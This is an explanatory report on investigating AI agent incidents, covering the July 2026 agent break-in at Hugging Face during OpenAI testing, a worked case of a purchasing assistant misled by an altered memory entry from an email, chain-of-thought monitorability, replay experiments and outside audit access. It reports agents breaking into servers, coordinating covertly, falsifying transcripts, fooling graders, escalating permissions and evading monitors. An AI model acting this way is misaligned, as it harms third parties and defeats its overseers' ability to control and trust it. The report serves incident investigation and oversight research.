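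Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to decipher most of the agents' encrypted material, according to a passage Schneier quotes. The results are easier to verify than those of OpenAI's automated reviews, because a person can usually tell whether deciphered text contains a working command. OpenAI used automated methods to review the reasoning in millions of past runs and reported that some kinds of misconduct had increased during training. It gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the reported increase might come from misclassification.

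### Where the accounts agree

The accounts by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues match closely on the main events. OpenAI dates the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on July 11, and Wijk and colleagues put it at around 04:40. OpenAI puts the first command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 that day, and Wijk and colleagues put it at around 16:00. Both reports attribute most of the activity to an unreleased research model and conclude that tasks the agents could not solve as intended pushed them towards cheating. Both investigations also found many attempts to fool automated checks but little effort to deceive people.

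This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate investigations would be. OpenAI gave the outside investigators their data, could redact their report, and drew on their findings for its own. The best independent confirmation comes from Hugging Face's server logs, which OpenAI did not control, but they cover only the break-in and not what happened inside OpenAI.

### Where they differ, and what would settle it

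Some of the differences are about numbers and dates.

| Question | Accounts | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents attacked? | Hugging Face: "an autonomous AI agent"; Wijk and colleagues: about 700 | An agent identifier on every outgoing request |
| When did the main board start? | OpenAI: 16:01 UTC on July 8; Wijk and colleagues: about 23:00 | The first entries, matched to exactly timed transcripts |
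| How many working Hugging Face credentials did an agent find on July 10? | OpenAI: 14; Wijk and colleagues: two | The agent's message, matched to Hugging Face's login records |
| How many ExploitGym tasks were impossible? | OpenAI: 22% never solved; ExploitGym's authors: 30% to 40% impossible as intended | How models reached each correct answer |

Hugging Face's timeline, which skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, opens by describing a single agent. The agents shared credentials and a staging point, so hundreds of them could easily have looked like one attacker from outside. The figure of 700 includes agents that only helped prepare the attack, for instance by searching for credentials.

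The two start times for the board may describe different events. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the board made test entries about seven hours before posting its first message. OpenAI's 16:01 entry was probably one of those tests. Investigators can get the time of an entry from a storage log, but they need the transcript to tell whether the agent meant anyone to read it.

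The figures for impossible tasks measure different things. If a model found the right answer to a task by cheating, OpenAI's count of unsolved tasks would exclude that task, even if the intended method could not work.

The two accounts differ more seriously on the falsified transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The graders and monitors may have used other logs, or OpenAI may have meant only changes made after a log was written. OpenAI could settle this by releasing the copies of the 96 transcripts that its graders and monitors received. A separate record of the commands each machine ran would show whether the investigators missed any falsified results.

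The accounts also emphasise different motives. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Hugging Face seems to have become more cautious, since Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports an edit that replaced stronger wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

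The evidence supports both motives to some extent. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By this classification, 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The grader was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

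The agents' final submissions might have shown what they wanted the information for. But many agents stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, apparently because something outside the test ended their runs, and all 11 of the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. They probably never submitted their work. Investigators could also have restarted the research model from a saved point and changed what it believed about the grader, but OpenAI had deactivated the model, and the outside investigators could not use it.

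## Testing explanations of why an agent acted

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could date most of what the agents did but were much less sure why the agents did it. The furniture maker has the same difficulty with a single payment. Its records show that the purchasing assistant looked up the altered bank details a minute before it submitted the payment, which suggests that it took the account number from the altered memory entry. But the email of March 3 may still have been in the mailbox, and the assistant might have taken the number from there whatever its memory contained.

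Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators can't tell the cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it by reading a finished transcript. They recommend restoring the agent to a point before the decision, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the agent continue. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best method of reading transcripts identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time. Current models may do better, but the harmful tool call still stands out in a transcript, even though the agent has usually settled on it at an earlier step.

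### Three kinds of cause

An investigator needs a list of possible causes before testing any of them. Ezell and colleagues adapted their list from how aviation and other safety-critical industries analyse accidents.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible example in March | Information needed to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | The scaffold let the assistant change bank details without confirmation | System documentation, change logs, scaffold logs |
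| Contextual factor | The task, the tools and the information the agent received | The email gave a false account number | User prompts, outside text, tool versions and tool state |
| Cognitive error | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model did not question an account that had changed a week earlier | Reasoning, responses and actions |

The agent's reasoning, responses and actions also help to test the other two kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to describe a flaw in the agent's output, and don't assume that agents think as people do. These errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the system and its context, so one incident can have a cause in every row.

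Even a developer with full access may be unable to settle on one cause. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

To make such causes testable, they recommend that developers and deployers keep a change log for each model version, covering new training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffold code. Where possible, an incident report should include the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. It should also link to archived copies of any public web pages about the tools, as they stood at the time. They suggest keeping activity logs for longer when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account, as the purchasing assistant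 can, even if nobody has reported a problem.

### What the model wrote before it acted

Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. If the assistant had written "this supplier changed banks last week, so use the new account", an investigator would have a strong lead. How far investigators can rely on such text depends on how often it includes what drove the choice.

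Researchers usually test a model's explanations with hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint across 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of those runs in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier research with the same kinds of hint had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. None of these is among today's strongest models. The rates also depend on how the runs are classified,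 and Young reports that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same 10,276 runs.

So a chain of thought that never mentioned the altered bank details would not rule them out as the cause.

Some researchers think the hint test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no influence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead defines reasoning as faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning rather than bypassing it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning. A scratchpad can be useful evidence without fully explaining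 how the model reached its answer.

This comparison suggests that the value of an agent's written reasoning depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. It also cites work showing that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Breaking into another company's servers takes a lot of planning, and the Hugging Face investigators learned much from the agents' reasoning. Paying an invoice from stored details takes very little planning, so the assistant's reasoning might contain nothing useful.

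The strongest case for using chains of thought comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which used 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In some evaluations, the researchers changed the model's situation and checked whether a monitor, another AI model, could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps the model had taken to solve a problem, or determine whether it had cheated. Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and final outputs, but did badly on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user.

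That advantage may be shrinking. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. In September, the model card for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use its chain of thought, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI explains that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed it to, and that OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed in unrelated text. Astra also uses a looped design, which repeats some of the model's internal processing before it writes each piece of text. Safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about later models that might extend the design and leave people nothing readable.

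An investigator should therefore treat a stated reason as a lead to test, and infer little if no reason is given. A stated reason is more useful if it includes a detail the investigator can check, such as the date of an email.

### What a summary leaves out

The furniture maker may not have the full chain of thought, because some providers release only a summary. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the hidden reasoning of the Claude models it examined was about five times as long as the summary, and a cheaper, less capable model typically writes such summaries. If a summary doesn't mention the altered account, the furniture maker can't tell whether the assistant's model never mentioned it or the summarising model dropped it.

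METR (2026) found that monitors caught 80% of GPT-5's hidden side tasks when they could read its full reasoning, compared with 52% when they couldn't. Summarised reasoning made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because monitors already caught that model very often.

A deployer that keeps only final answers loses even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in the hint experiments, 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained words related to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. These figures exaggerate how much the reasoning explains, because a keyword can appear even when the hint had no effect. They still show how much an investigator could miss by reading only the answers.

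Follow-up questions can recover some of this. OpenAI's researchers left the original prompt, reasoning and answer in the context window and asked the model questions such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitors detected more when they saw the model's reply, and the improvement was larger when they could also read the reasoning behind it. An investigator who questions a copy of the assistant should therefore save the new reasoning too, if the provider releases it.

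### Replaying the decision

A replay tests an explanation directly. For the March payment, it would have six steps:

1. Restore the same model version, settings, system prompt and tool descriptions.
2. Rebuild the memory store and the context window as they were just before the decision.
3. Replace the real tools with copies that return the recorded responses, so that no money moves.
4. Run the assistant many times without any changes, and check that it behaves as it did originally.
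5. Change one element and run it the same number of times.
6. Compare how often the wrong payment occurs.

The investigator also has to choose where to restart the run. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps all earlier steps fixed and edits only the text the model receives at one decision. Rerunning the whole task takes more compute, and the result is harder to interpret because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

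Shah's method helps find the decision to examine by restarting the agent before each step in turn, letting it choose again without any edits, and recording how often the bad outcome follows. Restarting at an early, irrelevant step can also change the outcome, because the agent makes all its later choices again. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The decisive step comes before the tool call that sends the money.

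The two decisions to test at the furniture maker are the payment on March 10 and the assistant's decision on March 3 to replace the bank details because of an email.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to change what an agent sees. This table applies them to the payment.

| Change | In the March case | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the history | Restore the account ending in 2210 | Whether the false number mattered |
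| Relabel the source | Present the same number as part of an unverified email | Whether the assistant relied on it because it was in the memory store |
| Substitute neutral text | Replace the delivery note with another of the same length | Whether any edit at all changes the result |
| Insert an error | Add a false number to a night when the assistant paid correctly | Whether a false number is enough to cause a wrong payment |

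Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments in which researchers gave models identical false claims but relabelled their source. Models openly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it seemed to come from their own earlier reasoning.

An edit can also create a situation that could never have occurred. If the investigator restored the correct number in memory but left the false one in a queued payment, the assistant would face a conflict that did not exist in March. The investigator should either correct both or restart from a point before the false number spread.

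### Seventeen wrong payments out of 20

Suppose the investigator restarts the assistant 40 times, each time just before it looks up the bank details. The memory store contains the altered account number in 20 runs and the original in the other 20, and everything else is the same. The figures are invented.

| Account in the memory store | Wrong payments | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending in 4471 (altered) | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
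| Ending in 2210 (original) | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |

The intervals show how uncertain each rate is after 20 runs. They use the Wilson method, which Shah also uses. For a rate p in n runs, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 17 out of 20, this is (0.946 ± 0.184) / 1.192, or 0.64 to 0.95.

The rates differ by 80 percentage points (95% interval roughly 52 to 91). If the altered entry had no effect, a difference this large or larger would occur by chance about once in five million experiments.

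The investigator can also estimate how many of the wrong payments the entry caused. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure, the minimum share of outcomes attributable to a change. With p₁ as the rate with the altered entry and p₀ as the rate without it,

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.85 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 94%.

This is a minimum because the entry might also have prevented a few wrong payments, which would hide some of those it caused. With so few runs, the true minimum could be as low as about 60%.

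Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. If the counts had been 12 and 8 out of 20, the interval for the difference would run from −10 to 46 points, and the investigator could not say whether the entry mattered. The investigator would need about 97 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 40%.

The exceptions are worth reading too. In the one run where the assistant made a wrong payment with the original entry, it may have found the false number in the old email. In the three runs with the altered entry but no wrong payment, it may have asked the bookkeeper to confirm the account. If so, asking for confirmation could be a simple safeguard.

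The experiment shows that the altered entry made wrong payments far more likely in the replay. Whether the same was true on March 10 depends on how closely the replay matches that night. The experiment can't show who sent the email or whether they meant to deceive anyone, and it doesn't rule out other causes. For example, if the investigator keeps the altered entry but adds the rule about phoning suppliers to the context window, and wrong payments fall to 1 in 20, then the payment depended on both the false number and the absence of the rule.

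Changing one thing at a time would give each of these causes credit for the full 80 points, or 160 in total. Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, which averages a cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. The false number adds nothing if it comes first, while the rule is still in the context window, and 80 points if it comes second, after the rule is gone. It therefore averages 40 points, as does the missing rule. Shah has checked this method only on small artificial systems with known causes. The equal split doesn't determine who should bear the loss, since a court may care more about who could have prevented it.

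### Why a replay can differ from the original run

Repeated runs are necessary because identical inputs can leave different traces, as Gruber and Hilgert found with OpenClaw. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, but Shah points out that hosted models still vary and that some current models may not accept a temperature setting.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of addition can affect the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the chips add numbers. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the text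 may change too.

Engineers can write inference software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group, though this usually makes it slower. Shah found that runs replayed exactly on a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. The furniture maker can't arrange this for a model it rents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept that exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models, in which case investigators have to compare rates.

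The environment can vary even when the model doesn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one and ran a fixed series of actions without a language model. All the restored copies of a state agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. An investigator who compared only the copies would have missed these differences. They arose because the snapshots left out the random number generator's position in its sequence, and restoring that position removed them all.

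*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports a similar problem in 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The researchers reran the agents' recorded code without calling a model. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When the researchers reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the extra mismatches under the declared settings were in text about when login tokens expired. Ignoring the printed text reduced the difference between the two methods from 26 runs to four. Ignoring the text may be acceptable for checking the final database, but a live agent could react to the different text.

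Two versions of a run can also have matching records but behave differently later. Liu and Lu rebuilt one run in two ways that both passed all their checks. In each version, they then logged out of the current session and tried to add a playlist with a login token from earlier in the run. One version rejected the token because the logout had cancelled it, while the other accepted it because the logout had cancelled a different token. The database didn't record this difference. For the purchasing assistant, an investigator should check which logins still worked on the night of the payment.

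Websites and other outside services change, so a replay needs recordings of what they returned. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe *Who&When Pro*, which replays a run up to a chosen step with saved tool responses and then inserts one error. Recordings only cover requests that the agent made the first time. If the assistant decides in a replay to email the supplier, there is no saved reply, so the investigator has to invent one or stop the run. Stopped runs need to be reported separately, because counting them as correct payments would distort the comparison.

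Another option is to rebuild the environment by repeating the agent's recorded actions. In research that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, Min and colleagues did this in AppWorld at 590 points where compaction had shortened an agent's context. They compared how the agent continued with the summary and with a fuller history. The same design could test whether compaction had removed the phone rule. Min and colleagues did not measure whether the rebuilt environments matched the originals. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing replay method that reports such a measurement, and they recommend that every replay include an unedited run to compare with the original. An incident leaves only one original run, so the furniture maker could also replay several ordinary nights and check the results against its records.

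A replay may be impossible once the model has been retired, as in the Hugging Face investigation. A newer version may treat the same memory entry differently. By testing it, the furniture maker could learn whether its current assistant is at risk, but not why the old one paid. A deployer that expects a dispute should therefore ask its provider at once when the model will be retired, and run the replay before then.

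Finally, an agent may behave differently if its input looks like a test, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its evaluations. A simulated bank with round balances and invented suppliers might make the assistant more careful than it was in March, so the investigator would underestimate the effect of the altered entry. Using the real emails, names and amounts from that night reduces this risk. The investigator can also search the assistant's reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model can change its behaviour without mentioning the test.

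## What access outside auditors receive

To replay the March payment, an investigator needs the purchasing assistant's saved state, copies of its tools and the model itself. The furniture maker and its provider hold all of these. An outsider, such as the unpaid timber supplier or a safety researcher, can see them only if the companies agree or the law requires it. A company that agrees usually sets the terms of access, and those terms determine which of its claims the outsider can check.

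### What each kind of access can establish

The table starts with the access that is easiest to get. The later kinds usually need more cooperation from the company.

| Access | Task queue | Memory | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public behaviour: using the agent as a customer | Whether a test job runs on time, or stays cancelled | Whether a test entry persists, and disappears after deletion | Whether the agent carries out a harmless test action |
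| Logs and transcripts | Which logged tasks started, finished or failed | What the agent read and wrote through logged tools | Which permissions the agent used |
| Live state, read-only | What is waiting now, and for whose approval | Current entries and saved versions | Grants and logins in force now |
| Source code and configuration | Every place where work can wait; when the software checks approvals | What the software saves, retrieves and deletes | Routes around a control, including unused ones |
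| Staff interviews | Informal schedules and manual changes | Why somebody edited an entry | Exceptions that nobody wrote down |
| Running the model on a copy of the state | What the agent does when a task comes due | Whether an entry changes the agent's action | Whether the agent would use a permission it has never used |

More of one kind of access can't make up for a lack of another. Suppose the furniture maker claims that a person approves every payment above €10,000. An auditor can use the logs to match each past payment to an approval. The source code might reveal that the command tool lets the assistant bypass the rule, even if it has never done so. The live queue would show whether the software is holding a large payment now. And the bookkeeper might mention that on Fridays her deputy approves everything without opening it, which no file records.

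A customer account gives an auditor the least access but requires no negotiation. Anyone can open an account with a hosted agent, schedule a job, cancel it and see whether it runs anyway. The result applies only to that account and product version.

Outside auditors often receive documents and interviews, which give them more than public information but less than direct access to the system. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this non-public evidence. Such access can quickly teach an auditor how a system is supposed to work. However, written answers are the company's own account, and an auditor who can't look at the system can check only whether the answers are consistent.

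### Grades of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed a scale for this. AVERI is a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of the leading AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January (Fortune, 2026).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by AVERI and outside co-authors, defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require secure access to non-public information. For example, if a company claimed to delete agents' memories after 30 days, an auditor would verify the deletion and evaluate whether 30 days was suitable.

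*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Higher levels allow more confidence in the findings. AAL-1 audits are limited in duration, while AAL-4 involves continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

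In an interview for Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. An operator could do something similar by clearing the agent's task queue just before an inspection. An auditor could guard against this by inspecting without warning, or by comparing the queue with records that the operator doesn't control.

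AVERI also wants auditors to examine whole organisations, including how they use AI internally, protect information and make safety decisions. This approach suits persistent state because much of it doesn't belong to any one model. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' message board was in a package repository, so auditors who examined only the model would have missed it.

### Three engagements in 2026

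In 2026, METR took part in three engagements that gave outsiders access on very different terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models. After the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues investigated at OpenAI's offices. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in the same summer, in which METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

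| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | February 16 to March 16 | Six days between July 29 and August 16 | July 21 to August 11 |
| Main access | Internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board; nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Internal code and documentation; some technical staff |
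| Company's control over the public text | Could withhold non-public evidence | Could redact non-public information | Could redact sensitive information from a broad summary |
| Could the authors tell readers about redactions? | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Not independently |

The Frontier Risk Report covers the most companies. It documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, agents gave themselves more permissions or tried to hide what they had done. The count includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it can't show how often agents behave this way or which company has the fewest problems.

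METR gave each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* quotes METR's statement that the companies had "no editorial control". A company could therefore withhold the evidence for a conclusion it disliked, but it could not stop METR from publishing the conclusion. METR also said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the public report noted otherwise.

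In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's systems, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not assess whether OpenAI had removed everything the agents left in its systems, although agents had used such leftovers to regain access on July 19.

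The private version of the investigators' report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They put paraphrases in curly brackets and added angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent had meant. This is a sensible way to handle the restriction, but readers can't check whether the paraphrases are fair. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model was trained and used.

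The day before the investigation began, METR published a list of what such investigators need. According to The Decoder, they need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or test environments, interview staff, and run automated searches of the training data. Wijk and colleagues got transcripts and interviews, but they could not run the main model, and the investigation did not cover the causes of the behaviour in training. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not retrieve it themselves.

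The monitoring pilot gave outsiders a closer look at OpenAI's software, with tighter limits on what they could publish. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. Both researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a summary. The two organisations said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they had not designed the pilot to give the public a full picture.

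According to CNA, the researchers also estimated that between 75% and 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, counting only models that matched or exceeded GPT-5.5. Up to a quarter of this traffic may therefore have been ineligible and would have produced no alert, whatever the agents did. The system may also have checked less than the eligible share, because eligible traffic isn't necessarily monitored. An auditor who relied on the system's alerts to count incidents would have had to allow for this gap.

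The pilot also found weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. Their findings apply to the system as it was on or before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it during the pilot.

### What the September pledges produced

On September 12, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. By December the two companies had very different arrangements in place.

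Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on similar risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

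Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

The exception for customer data is the most important one for auditing agents' stored state. The METR team could examine the agents that Anthropic's own staff use, including their permissions and records. It would presumably not see the furniture maker's memory store, even if Anthropic hosted it. An outside check on customers' agents would need a separate arrangement, probably with the customers' consent.

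METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but receive less information. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers who see that an outside organisation has "evaluated" a model therefore need to know which tier it was in.

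On October 20 and November 5, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, according to its list of posts. METR had reviewed such reports before it had employee-level access, so these reviews alone don't show how much the new access has added.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

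- Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's proposal.
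- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

A company can grant an auditor deep access and still control much of what it sees, as OpenAI does with Apollo. Apollo can use code, training data, training records and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

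Apollo may interview employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Apollo also can't publish what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

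One claim Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have never attempted this kind of subversion during internal use. To support that claim, Apollo needs records that cover nearly all internal use. If those records come from the monitoring system that METR and Redwood tested, Apollo will need to know how much traffic it now covers.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, who can ask to speak to more employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking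 the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

Anthropic has so far largely delivered employee-level access, but only to one evaluator. OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman promised. If the OpenAI assessments started when the agreements were signed, Transluce's would end in late December and Apollo's in March 2027. By early December, the OpenAI agreements had probably produced terms of access but no completed assessments.

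### The dispute over the terms

AI companies say they want outside evaluators. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), for example, calls independent evaluations critical to the safety ecosystem. Disagreement remains over what evaluators may see and who decides what the public learns.

The Straits Times reports that companies worry evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Indian Express that inspectors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. However, those inspectors usually work under laws that define their powers and confidentiality duties, while an AI evaluator relies on a contract with the company.

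Security is a more practical concern, because each outsider with access gives attackers another target. Anthropic also says that malicious actors could use some of its safety information. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce this risk by leaving the most sensitive material on the company's premises, as those in the monitoring pilot did.

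Privacy is the best reason to restrict access to stored state. If an agent handles email for a furniture maker, for example, its memory may contain messages from suppliers who never agreed to let a safety researcher in another country read them. But auditors can check many claims about queues and permissions without reading any messages, so privacy is a better reason to limit the content they see than to refuse them access.

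METR argues that voluntary access is valuable and that evaluators shouldn't discourage it. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues say they knew a harsh result might make companies less willing to invite researchers after the next incident. They acknowledge this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stand by their substantive conclusions. They accepted no payment, although OpenAI gave them free computing credits. OpenAI also suggested changes to the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response.

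Critics see this as evidence that investigators can't be fully independent if they need the company's goodwill. Some want investigators to have full control over what they publish and powers like those of air accident investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records after a crash. The aircraft's manufacturer may help gather facts, but doesn't write the board's conclusions. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was.

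OpenAI replies that it invited the researchers, supported the publication of their report and set an important precedent. METR can also point out that OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them far more data than it had originally planned. Those extra visits mattered because, according to Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, they learned some of the most important facts, including how the agents had organised themselves, only on the last day.

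That example supports both sides. OpenAI voluntarily extended the visit beyond the original two days, which led to a much better report. But it could have declined, and readers would not have known what they were missing. The critics' case seems stronger for serious incidents, where a company has the most to lose from a full account. For routine evaluations, negotiated access may be the quickest way to learn anything, provided the evaluator can publish the scope, the refusals and the redactions. The monitoring pilot didn't meet that condition, but Anthropic's agreement with METR does.

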